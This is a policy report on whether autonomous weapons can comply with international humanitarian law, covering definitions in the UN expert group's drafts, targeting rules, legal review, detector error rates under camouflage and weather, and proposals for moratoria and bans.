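# Policy Options for Autonomous Weapons That Cannot Comply with International Humanitarian Law

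## Autonomous weapons and the rules of war they must meet

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Navies have used some since 1980, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer designs search larger areas for more kinds of target. For some of these, it is doubtful that any soldier using them could comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the sides in a war may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting.

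Suppose an army sends a drone across the front line to destroy enemy supply trucks, and jamming cuts the radio link a few minutes into the flight. The drone keeps searching. Its software compares the camera image with a stored pattern for a military truck, and it dives at the first vehicle that matches. The people who launched it don't know which truck that will be. It could be carrying shells, or it could be a truck of the same model that was sold off years ago and now has a family and their furniture in the back.

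A government that doubts its army can use this drone lawfully has three options. It can stop developing the drone. It can let the drone find targets but leave weapon release, the decision to use force against a particular target, to a person, in which case a drone that has lost its link could not strike. Or it can limit what and where the drone may attack, for instance only tanks in areas that civilians have left. Governments can also apply different options to different weapons.

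### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into steps. NATO's sequence for targets that appear at short notice is find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Someone detects an object, identifies it, selects it from among the candidates, decides to attack it, fires, and checks the result. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) also describes the slower procedure that NATO staffs use for targets they know about in advance. They put a candidate on a list, check the quality of the intelligence, ask whether the law allows the attack, and rank the remaining candidates. Just before firing, the crew must still confirm that the object they are about to attack is the listed target. Selection in this sense is a gradual narrowing of candidates, and Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, thinks a machine could in principle take over any stage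 of it.

Remotely piloted drones, decision-support systems and autonomous weapons differ in which steps of an attack people carry out. Decision-support systems are software that proposes targets to people, who decide whether to attack.

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pilot watches the video feed | Software scans images, signals and other data | The weapon's sensors scan an area |
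| Identify | Pilot or analyst | Software suggests, an analyst checks | Software compares sensor readings with a target profile |
| Select | Pilot or commander | Software may rank candidates, a person picks | The weapon takes a match |
| Decide to attack | A person, for this target | A person, for this target | A person, at activation, for whatever matches later |
| Fire | Pilot | A separate weapon, on a person's order | The weapon |
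| Assess | Pilot or analyst | Software or analyst | The weapon, or staff afterwards |

A person makes the decision in every column, but knows much less in the last one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a mandate to promote IHL, bases its argument on this difference. It writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that a person always decides to launch the weapon, but does not choose the specific target and probably will not know when or where the strike will come.

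For example, the Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive on. Its operators launch it into a set area, where it searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks any match without further confirmation. The American HARM missile also homes in on radar emissions, but its operator fires it at a specific radar that has already been chosen, so the missile corrects its aim without selecting a target. A pilot flies the truck-hunting drone while the link holds, but the drone becomes an autonomous weapon if the link is lost. The ICRC would not call it autonomous if the pilot had already marked one truck and the drone only homed in on that truck, because the ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only lock on to a target somebody has chosen.

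Decision-support systems do not count as autonomous weapons because they apply no force. Israel's Habsora, according to press reports that Sari cites, cross-references telephone, imagery and location data to propose targets, and at least one human decision comes between its proposal and a strike. Sari notes, however, that some decision-support tools may leave the operator with little to do except confirm.

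No fielded weapon runs the whole sequence alone. The Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun, comes close within a very narrow scope. It searches, tracks, evaluates the threat, fires and checks the kill with no operator input during the engagement, but people decide beforehand what counts as a threat. The usual counter-example is the Turkish Kargu-2 munition. A UN panel reported its use against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020 and credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari argues that the panel's account, even taken at face value, does not show that the munition developed and validated its own targets. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, such weapons will take over only the last part of the work, matching what they sense against a profile that people wrote.

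### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC's definition covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, sensor readings such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature trigger the strike when they match a generalized target profile, which is the set of readings that the weapon treats as a sign of a target. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. It includes mines, some loitering munitions and guns like the Phalanx. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same words in its directive, defining an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

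Other definitions have been far narrower. British military doctrine once reserved the term for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", according to DIIS's *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*. Few if any weapons then in service would have met that definition, so a ban based on it would have changed little or nothing. In 2018 the United Kingdom still excluded the Phalanx because, it argued, the system detects targets within set parameters but does not select them by its own reasoning. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, but Sari finds that delegations in Geneva widely leave them out because a separate protocol already governs them.

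Those delegations meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. After informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to formulate elements of an international instrument, without prejudging whether it would be legally binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to diplomats preparing the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* and said the group had spent 30 days in formal meetings on it between 2024 and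 2026. In November the parties chose to spend two more years drafting.

Paragraph 25 of the report contains the group's definition, or "characterization", of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which Sari quotes and analyzes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Such a system is a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operating the system, and the engagement must happen "in a way that results in loss of life".

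Nine months earlier, the main sentence of the definition did not mention death. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December, defined the weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A sub-paragraph added that a weapon still met the definition even if it could be used without killing, for example to destroy equipment or injure people.

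The new phrase "results in loss of life" matters for a weapon like the Harpy, which an army might use only against radars, on many missions killing nobody. The Harpy plainly counted under the December draft, but a government that wanted to exclude it could now argue that destroying an empty radar doesn't meet the new condition. The chair tried to prevent that argument before the text was adopted without a vote. According to a UN machine transcript, he recorded the understanding that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement, and that the purpose for which a system was designed doesn't matter. On this reading, a Harpy counts because it can kill a radar's crew, even if a particular strike kills nobody. By the same logic, a gun with an autonomous mode should count even while its crew fires it by hand. Only a system that could not kill anyone,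 perhaps a launcher that throws nets over small drones, would be excluded. The chair's reading makes better sense of the sentence, but an oral understanding carries less weight than written text, and states could easily revive the argument when they draft the instrument itself.

In August the ICRC (2026) called the draft definition workable and warned against reducing its scope. On 31 August, in the debate transcribed in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" or a reference to causing death, and said this would leave the compromise intact. Ireland objected that it would undermine the compromise. Panama objected that IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death, and protects their property, so a definition confined to killing would conflict with existing law. New Zealand feared that the text would be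 too narrow and wanted any such addition to make clear that "lethal" describes what a weapon can do. A later UN transcript records Japan's reply that "with lethal force" would not confine the text to weapons whose use ends in death.

The choice of verbs has been nearly as difficult. In 2019 the group wrote of autonomy in identification, selection "or" engagement, which covers a weapon that automates any one of them. Later drafts use "and", so a weapon must automate all of the listed functions, and fewer weapons qualify. The chair dropped "identify" in May 2025, reasoning that selecting a target includes identifying it, then restored it in December because some delegations saw identification and selection as separate phases.

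To keep guided missiles out of the definition, the June 2026 draft also excluded any system when the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Ireland saw a loophole, since the longer a weapon searches, the more outdated its operator's judgement about that group becomes. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would have required a person to pick each one. Under the draft's looser wording, an army might describe "the trucks on that road" as a group it had chosen, and so take the jammed drone out of the definition.

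### What the user of a weapon must know

IHL places duties on people and states, not on drones, so the question for each rule is what the person using a drone would need to know to obey it.

The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. The user of the truck-hunting drone must therefore know that any vehicle in the search area that fits the profile is serving the enemy's forces. This is easier with a tank or a warship, which is a military objective by nature and will still be one an hour later. A truck is a civilian object unless an army is using it or intends to, and a camera may not show the difference.

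Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. To comply, the user must know roughly how many civilians will be near any truck the drone might hit, and how much losing that truck would hurt the enemy. An ammunition truck on an empty road and the same truck beside a clinic can look identical to the drone's software, even though proportionality could permit the first attack and forbid the second.

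Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets, spare civilians and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The user must know, among other things, whether anyone can still call the drone off if a column of evacuees turns onto the road, and nobody can once the radio link is gone.

People who are hors de combat (out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture) may not be attacked, even if they wear the enemy's uniform. Someone who sends a drone against infantry must know that the soldier it finds will not have surrendered or collapsed from a wound by the time it strikes, since either can happen in seconds.

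A soldier with a rifle judges the target moments before firing, but the user of an autonomous weapon activates it minutes or hours before it strikes. Lawyers disagree about what the law requires of the user given that delay. The ICRC holds that the user must meet every duty at activation, by assessing every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and time it is active, and allowing for any change he or she could reasonably foresee. It concludes that this is possible only under strict limits on targets and surroundings. Sari thinks the user cannot do it in full even then. He argues that the duty to verify a target, in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions), applies to the actual person or object under attack, which nobody has found before launch. Part of the checking therefore necessarily happens on board, after activation. The ICRC does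 not accept that a machine process can make a legal determination.

Sari's reading fits the way these weapons work. But if the drone does some of the verification, a careful commander cannot make up for poor software. The drone's lawful use then depends on how well its software distinguishes one truck from another in smoke, at dusk, and when the enemy is trying to fool it.

### Legal review

States are supposed to catch such problems through legal reviews before a weapon reaches the troops. In a legal review, a state checks for itself whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and no international inspector oversees the process. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires every party to the protocol to conduct a review when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The United States never joined the protocol, but its army's regulations also provide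 for reviews. Under the December 2025 draft, all states "should" conduct reviews, but this is not a requirement, and exchanging review practices is voluntary.

A review judges the weapon in general, while distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to each attack, so a drone that passes can still be used in an unlawful strike. Weapons also fall short of the law to different degrees, and reviewers may reject one outright or approve it with conditions. For the truck-hunting drone, they would need to know what its target profile contains, how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, and whether those error rates hold outside the test range. The ICRC points out that reviewers may be unable to understand or predict what some machine-learning systems will do. It considers a weapon this unpredictable to be indiscriminate by nature, because its user cannot direct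 it at a specific military objective.

It is not always clear which equipment reviewers should count as part of a weapon. The December draft's phrase "functionally integrated" limited the weapon to parts with a real link to its working. This excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The chair said that "operating together" conveys the same meaning. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network any of several sensors may supply the data for a given strike, and each is "capable of" contributing. Read literally, paragraph 25 could require a state to review equipment that is not a weapon.

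A weapon's software can change after its legal review. The December draft asked states to repeat the review after any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. If a manufacturer retrains the drone's recognition software every few weeks on new footage from the front, lawyers may have to review it just as often.

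## What it means that a weapon cannot comply

A reviewer who rejects a truck-hunting drone because it "cannot comply with IHL" could mean four things. The drone might be unlawful everywhere, or only where the army plans to use it. Its users might be unable to foresee what it will hit. Or the drone might work well enough, but the reviewer fears that a commander will misuse it. People in the debate often shift between these claims. A government that does the same can ban a weapon it only needed to restrict, or restrict one it should have dropped.

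### Four claims and the policies they call for

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS prohibits, in all circumstances, the use of weapons that are "inherently indiscriminate" or "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". The United States, in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), gives the example of a missile that appears to be inherently indiscriminate because its autonomous function performs erratically and hits civilian objects at random. A ban is the right response because the user cannot direct such a missile at anything.

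If "cannot comply" means unlawful in every use, hardly any weapon qualifies. A navy could lawfully fire even the erratic missile at an enemy fleet in mid-ocean, with nothing else in range. The ICRC instead asks whether a weapon can comply in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use, so the mid-ocean exception would not be enough for a missile built for land war to pass. Read strictly, the same test would also fail a drone that could comply only in deserts if its army expected to use it in cities too. The army could fix this by ruling out use in cities, without scrapping the drone.

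Many of the weapons at issue are lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. The ICRC's example is a weapon that attacks a certain type of troop carrier. Activating it where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike would be an indiscriminate attack. The same weapon might be lawful on a stretch of desert where only the army drives. Limits on use are enough in this case, and a ban would also prohibit the lawful uses.

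The December draft also prohibits weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. This depends on what the user can know beforehand, so a drone that hit only tanks for a month could still be prohibited if nobody could have predicted that it would. The ICRC has in mind weapons whose machine learning continues after activation, and swarms whose members react to one another in unplanned ways. It wants a ban where the unpredictability comes from the weapon's design, because restricting the circumstances of use would not remove it. Where the unpredictability comes from the circumstances, limits on use are enough. For example, an army that has never tested its drone's camera in a sandstorm can ground the drone during sandstorms until it has.

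Misusing a weapon is different from using one that cannot comply. If an officer adds the radar of a civilian airport to the target library of a loitering munition like the Harpy, the munition works as designed, but the officer has ordered an unlawful attack, just as if he had shelled the airport. Training, records of who entered which target, and prosecution address this better than a ban on the munition would. A strike that kills civilians by mistake is not necessarily misuse, since the law judges commanders on their good-faith assessment of the information they had at the time.

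### Who has to comply

Almost everyone in the Geneva talks agrees that IHL binds people. The December draft places the law's obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and the United States and the ICRC hold the same view. They disagree about what a person must do to meet those obligations when a weapon picks the target later.

The United States asks whether a commander can use the weapon lawfully. It wrote in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) that the key issue is whether machines help to carry out the intention of commanders and operators. Its 2019 paper applies this to weapons activated before any specific target is known, such as a vehicle's active protection system that fires at incoming rockets, or anti-tank mines laid in a mountain pass where tanks may never arrive. The commander respects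 distinction by intending to hit only military objectives and using a weapon that reliably does so. For proportionality, the commander judges before activation whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. According to a UN machine transcript, Türkiye took a compatible position when the GGE closed, saying that the report's references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

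Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, has argued since its report *Losing Humanity* (2012) that some judgements cannot be made in advance. Its main example is proportionality, which depends on the situation, and it doubts that programmers could foresee every situation a weapon will meet. Suppose the drone finds its ammunition truck 20 minutes after launch, but the artillery battery waiting for the shells has just surrendered. Destroying the truck now brings little advantage, so a civilian death that the commander could have justified at launch may be excessive, but the settings entered at launch cannot account for the surrender.

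The wording of the proportionality rule partly favours the United States, because it concerns expected harm and anticipated advantage. Every proportionality judgement is therefore a forecast, including a bomber crew's. But the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful continues after launch, and the ICRC infers from this that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. The United States also says that merely activating a weapon might not be an "attack", whereas the ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. On the ICRC's view, the commander cannot make the proportionality judgement any later than activation, which is why it insists on strict limits beforehand.

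The two positions lead to different conclusions about a soldier who surrenders after launch. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone at 14:00 to attack infantry in a trench. At 14:10 a soldier lays down his rifle and climbs out with his hands raised. At 14:11 the drone selects him and dives.

Under the American approach, the legality of the launch depends on what the commander knew at 14:00. If the enemy was attacking in strength and nothing suggested that anyone would give up, the launch may have been lawful. If the unit was surrounded and its men had been surrendering all morning, the commander should have expected more of them to do so. A court can assess these facts. The approach also matches how lawyers treat artillery, since a gunner is not at fault when someone raises his hands while the shell is in the air. However, the gunner aimed before the surrender, while the drone selected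 the soldier a minute after he became protected, when any rifleman who saw him would have had to hold fire.

If a person must judge at the moment of attack, nobody did so at 14:11. Software might make the judgement instead, but the ICRC doubts that it could do so reliably. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a weapon and raising his hands can look much like one preparing to shoulder it. States also disagree about what signals surrender. The United States and Canada take a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium take it as surrender. An unconscious soldier cannot give any signal. IHL also prohibits denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC adds that sending large numbers of such drones against troops could amount to denying quarter when the drones cannot recognise people who are hors de combat.

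Requiring human judgement at the moment of impact for every weapon would also rule out a cruise missile that flies for an hour, which few lawyers would accept. The requirement matters most when the commander's assessment of the target may not stay accurate until impact. A tank at 14:00 is still a tank at 14:11, so the earlier assessment will usually hold, but an assessment of a person can become wrong in seconds. The American approach is therefore adequate for targets whose status is stable. It is inadequate for people unless someone is watching and can call the weapon off, because the risk that the assessment is out of date grows with every minute of flight.

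### The same detector in a desert and on a highway

Even a commander who takes full responsibility depends on how often the software is right, which varies by location. The following figures are hypothetical.

Suppose a detector recognises 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. The share of its alarms that are correct also depends on how many military vehicles (*m*) and civilian vehicles (*c*) pass in front of it. That share is 0.95*m* / (0.95*m* + 0.01*c*).

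| Setting | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 100 | 100 | 95 | 1 | about 99% |
| Highway | 100 | 10,000 | 95 | 100 | about 49% |

The software is identical in both rows, but civilian traffic on the highway is so heavy that even a 1% error rate produces as many false alarms as there are military vehicles to find. If each drone dives at its first alarm, about half the drones will hit civilian vehicles. An army that tested the detector on equal numbers of each kind would report that 99% of alarms were correct, and might never suspect the problem. To reach 99% on the highway as well, the detector would have to flag only about one civilian vehicle in 10,000.

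IHL sets no maximum error rate, so neither case can be decided from the table alone. The United States would consider, among other things, how the weapon's rate of false alarms compares with a person's and whether other intelligence supports the alarm. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. If alarms are wrong half the time, there is considerable doubt about whether a truck is a military target, and an autonomous weapon strikes without a person checking the alarm first. A reviewer could reasonably approve this detector for the desert but not for the highway.

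### How recognition fails outside training conditions

Unlike the detector in the example, real detectors often perform worse in one place than in another. The software learns to recognise vehicles from training images and can fail when it is used on vehicles that look different, a problem engineers call distribution shift. TNO, a Dutch research institute that works for the defence ministry, has measured this effect with military vehicles in two studies.

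*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tests how well CLIP models, which match pictures with written descriptions, classify military vehicles obscured by weather or obstacles. The team collected about 50 photographs of each of 18 vehicle types, from the T-72 tank to an army truck, and tested the models on about 30 of each. They covered between 0% and 100% of each picture with grey specks for snow, streaks for rain, or larger blocks for obstacles such as walls. A model's robustness score is its average accuracy over all these levels, as a percentage of its accuracy on clear pictures. One model classified 55.6% of clear pictures correctly. After the team trained its final layer on 16 pictures per vehicle type, it classified 88.0% of clear pictures correctly, but its robustness to snow fell from 54.0% to 36.0%.

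Multiplying each pair of figures gives the model's average accuracy over all levels of snow, which was about 30% before the extra training and 32% after it. The training therefore raised average accuracy in snow by only about two percentage points, compared with 32 in clear weather. The average includes pictures that snow hides almost completely, so it does not predict accuracy in an ordinary snowfall, and grey specks are only a rough substitute for snow. Still, a buyer who saw only the clear-weather result would greatly overestimate how well the trained model works in snow.

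Camouflage caused a similar loss in the other study. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They then tested it on real photographs of seven of those types, 190 without camouflage and 303 with it. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when a detector names vehicles correctly and marks their positions closely, with 100 as a perfect score. The detector scored 86.6 on the uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones. Branches and leaves lowered the score most (to 54.1), followed by netting (to 60.4).

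These photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground in which a person could plainly see the vehicle. The detector had most trouble telling similar types apart, because camouflage hid the details that distinguish one tracked, turreted vehicle from another. All 15 types were military, so the study did not measure how often the software mistakes a bus for a tank. Confusing two types of tank can still lead a weapon to kill soldiers on its own side, if their army uses one of those types.

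An enemy can also design patterns to defeat the software. In the simulations of *ALLUDE* (2026), a single optimised texture on a vehicle cut a detector's score to zero in all nine weather conditions tested. Some earlier patterns worked at noon from a fixed viewpoint but weakened when the weather or camera angle changed, so tests from fixed viewpoints can overstate how well such patterns work. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) tested real clothing. Volunteers wore specially patterned garments in front of an infrared camera, which took 1,200 images in each kind of weather. The clothing defeated the detector in 78% of images in sunshine, 76% under cloud and 75% in fog.

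Hiding a military target on a busy road endangers civilians as well as hindering the attacker. If camouflage cut the illustrative detector's recognition rate from 95% to 50% and left its false alarms unchanged, only a third of its alarms on the highway would be correct. A searching drone that fails to recognize the tank also keeps flying and has more time to find something else. Decoys draw strikes to objects that only look military. A strike on a plywood launcher wastes a munition, and it can also kill residents if the launcher stands beside an apartment block. For such reasons the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. It expects users to understand, before they activate a weapon, how it responds to spoofing (false signals sent to deceive it) and other countermeasures.

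### The limits of testing and legal review

Tests can measure a weapon's error rates in the conditions tested, and whether a software update has made them worse. If tests show that a detector can handle rain but not leaves, reviewers can make that result a condition of use. The United States calls rigorous testing essential, and warns that using a weapon in ways its developers and testers did not have in mind could create unanticipated problems. An army would run this risk if it approved the truck detector in the desert and then moved it to the highway.

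Very low error rates are hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that the detector flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in 10,000, testers would need to run it on about 30,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. The vehicles would also have to resemble those on the roads where the army will fight. Armies can simulate much of this, and the December draft calls for testing with realistic simulations. But a simulation includes only the enemy tricks its designers thought of, and the enemy will look for others.

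Weapons that use machine learning are harder to review, especially if the software keeps learning after delivery. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* reports that some people call such weapons "unpredictable by design", because the software builds its own rules from data and may go on changing them. If the developer freezes the software before delivery, its rules stay the same, even if nobody fully understands them, and test results remain valid as long as conditions resemble the test. If the software keeps learning in the field, it may differ within weeks from the version that reviewers approved.

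The December draft tries to prevent this by calling on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Read narrowly, this would stop a drone from extending its own search area but not from changing how it recognizes trucks, because a recognition model is arguably not a mission parameter. To keep reviews useful, states would need to extend the provision to recognition software.

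They also disagree about whether a weapon must be explainable or only reliable. The United States asks how accurately and consistently the function performs. The ICRC considers that insufficient and likens using a weapon whose output the user cannot explain to blind firing. The draft that the GGE discussed in August required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, as the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes with approval. A good record can substitute for an explanation under the tested conditions, much as doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism they do not fully know. The record offers no guidance under other conditions, whereas a reviewer who knows that a detector relies on the outline of the gun barrel can at least guess how netting will affect it.

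Monitoring after delivery can narrow the gap. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines methods for detecting when the images a model receives no longer resemble its training data, using a search-and-rescue drone as one example. It measures both whether a method detects the change and how quickly. On a weapon, a warning delayed by a few seconds could come after the strike. A jammed drone cannot pass the warning to anyone, so it would have to abandon its mission automatically.

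### Whether machines could comply better than soldiers

Soldiers also misidentify targets, and some commit atrocities. *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, starts from this fact. Arkin argues that fear, anger, exhaustion and the wish for revenge lead people to kill unlawfully, and that a robot has none of these. A robot also doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can accept the risk of waiting until a threat is certain. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each intended strike against coded legal rules and blocks any strike that breaks them. His standard is that robots should do better than human soldiers, not that they should be perfect, and he has supported a moratorium until machines can be shown to meet it.

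The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) makes the case from existing weapons. It lists five ways in which automation can protect civilians:

- munitions that destroy or disable themselves when they miss or are no longer needed
- software that finds signs of civilians in hours of drone video
- better estimates of the damage a strike will do
- automated identification and engagement of targets, which can make strikes more accurate
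- robots and automated defences that give troops under fire more time before they have to shoot back

Much of this evidence concerns how precisely a weapon hits a target that people chose, not whether it can choose targets itself. In one of the paper's examples, American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam for seven years with hundreds of bombs before a handful of laser-guided ones destroyed it. Those bombs spared the surroundings, but people had chosen the bridge. The paper's air-to-air missile likewise guides itself to a target that its operator intended to hit. Two other weapons are more relevant: the CBU-105, a bomb that releases submunitions which look for armoured vehicles by themselves, and the land-based Phalanx, which shoots down incoming rockets and shells and so gives commanders more time to consider a response. Both are made for military objects, and neither has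 to determine whether a person is a fighter.

In its 2019 paper the United States went further, saying that using an autonomous weapon might sometimes be a precaution that an army should take. A weapon that attacked only enemy forces entering an area could plausibly be more discriminate than a minefield or artillery fire across the same ground, if it performs as described. The ICRC reaches the opposite conclusion from the same rule. If another feasible weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and spare more civilians, precautions may require the commander to use that one. The commander should compare the weapon with the best available alternative, and the result will differ from one attack to the next.

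Russia has made the broadest claims. It told the GGE in 2019 that autonomous weapons could be "more efficient than a human operator" by minimising errors, according to Digital Watch's *Russian Federation*. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* says Russia argues that these weapons are more precise, do not suffer fatigue or stress, and combine sensor data better, and that commanders keep control by planning the mission and being able to abort it. According to a UN machine transcript, Russia repeated at a CCW meeting in September 2026 that such weapons have big advantages under IHL and that it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions. It gave no error rates. A commander also cannot abort an attack once jamming has cut the link.

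Human Rights Watch replied in *Losing Humanity* that soldiers have compassion as well as fear. It gives the example of a frightened mother who runs towards her children because they are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise her fear and the children's game and hold fire, whereas a robot might detect a person running at it and two armed figures. The organisation adds that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on civilians, and that replacing them with machines would remove this check on rulers. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* says more generally that new military technologies, including AI, often increase the risks to civilians.

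Neither side has the data to show whether soldiers or machines make fewer errors when attacking people in the same situations. According to experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026), nobody has confirmed any use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. The machine should also be compared with a soldier aided by the same software, because the software could warn the soldier and leave the decision with a person. Machines also make mistakes in a different pattern. One frightened soldier may shoot at the wrong truck, but if software misidentifies a civilian truck, every drone running that version is liable to make the same mistake until someone notices and corrects it.

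### Whether the inability is permanent

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told the CCW parties in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that it makes "little sense" to ban weapons because of what today's technology cannot do. It asked what would happen if the technology improved, pointing to the sensors that help self-driving cars avoid pedestrians. CNAS (2015) had already said that lethal autonomous weapons are not inherently contrary to IHL if armies design and use them properly.

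Recognition is improving, as this argument implies it should. Stein and colleagues digitally added artificial branches and nets to some of their training photographs. When these pictures made up a quarter of the training set, the detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, and its score on uncamouflaged ones did not fall. That recovered 44% of the loss, although the training set contained no real camouflaged vehicles. Even plain black bars across the photographs raised the score to 62.6. In the weather study by van Woerden and colleagues, larger models did much better. In one family, accuracy averaged over all levels of snow rose from about 33% for the smallest version to 63% for the largest. The largest version also used sharper images, so size may not explain the whole gain, and a small drone may not have the computing power to run it. Still, a government that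 bases a permanent ban on today's recognition errors should expect to lose the argument within a few years.

However, enemies will keep designing new patterns and decoys, so a detector that passes this year may fail next year. An army therefore has to keep demonstrating compliance, and permanent approval would be a mistake.

Better recognition will not help when a target's lawfulness depends on something the camera cannot see. A perfect detector would still identify the family's truck as the military model it once was. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning but is carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. The bus looks the same throughout. Current intelligence could reveal the change if a working link delivered it to the weapon. Otherwise, the practical answer is to limit the weapon to targets whose status is visible and does not change,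 such as tanks and warships.

Human Rights Watch and the ICRC also argue that, whatever a weapon's error rate, some legal judgements belong to people and cannot be reduced to a formula. If they are right, a machine that matched the best officer on every test would still not satisfy the law, because no person would have made the judgement. Better engineering cannot refute this position, so governments have to accept or reject it as a reading of the law, or settle the question by writing a new rule.

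Governments that think the inability is temporary should write rules that can change. These rules would bar deployment until a weapon passes published tests in the conditions of its intended use, and require fresh tests when the software or the enemy's methods change. Governments would then have to stop manufacturers and ministries from setting easy tests. Governments that think the inability is permanent for some targets, above all people, have reason to prohibit weapons by what they attack, so that the rule still applies when the software changes. The truck-hunting drone falls under both approaches, because engineers may well train it to tell a truck from a bus in falling snow, but its sensors will still not show who owns the truck.

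## Halting development

Halting development is appealing because an army that never builds the truck-hunting drone does not have to work out which roads it may search. But people mean very different things by a halt, and some of their proposals would leave the drone legal.

### What each kind of halt would stop

| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would leave legal |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Testing, production, transfer and use, until states agree on rules | Research and design |
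| Ban on all autonomous weapons | Every step from development to use | Remotely piloted drones and decision-support systems |
| Ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Weapons that nobody could use within the law | Any weapon that its own government judges usable |
| Ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons | Weapons that attack people directly | Weapons that attack vehicles, radars or missiles |
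| One state's renunciation | That state's programmes | Every other state's programmes |
| A supplier's refusal | Some military uses of one company's product | Rival companies' products |

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, proposed the moratorium. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) asked the Human Rights Council to call on every state to suspend at least the "testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of these weapons until an international framework existed. The list omits research and design, so engineers could have kept writing the drone's software but could not have tested it on a range. The council took up the proposal on 30 May 2013. According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, this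 was the first time states had discussed the subject in an international forum.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, pushed for a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, only a few states were ready to discuss one at the time. Taken literally, a ban on all autonomous weapons would remove the Phalanx defensive gun from warships, so some advocates allow exceptions. A working paper from ICRAC (2018), a committee of experts formed to promote a ban, would permit a few defensive systems if they wait for a human decision as long as safety allows and never engage people autonomously.

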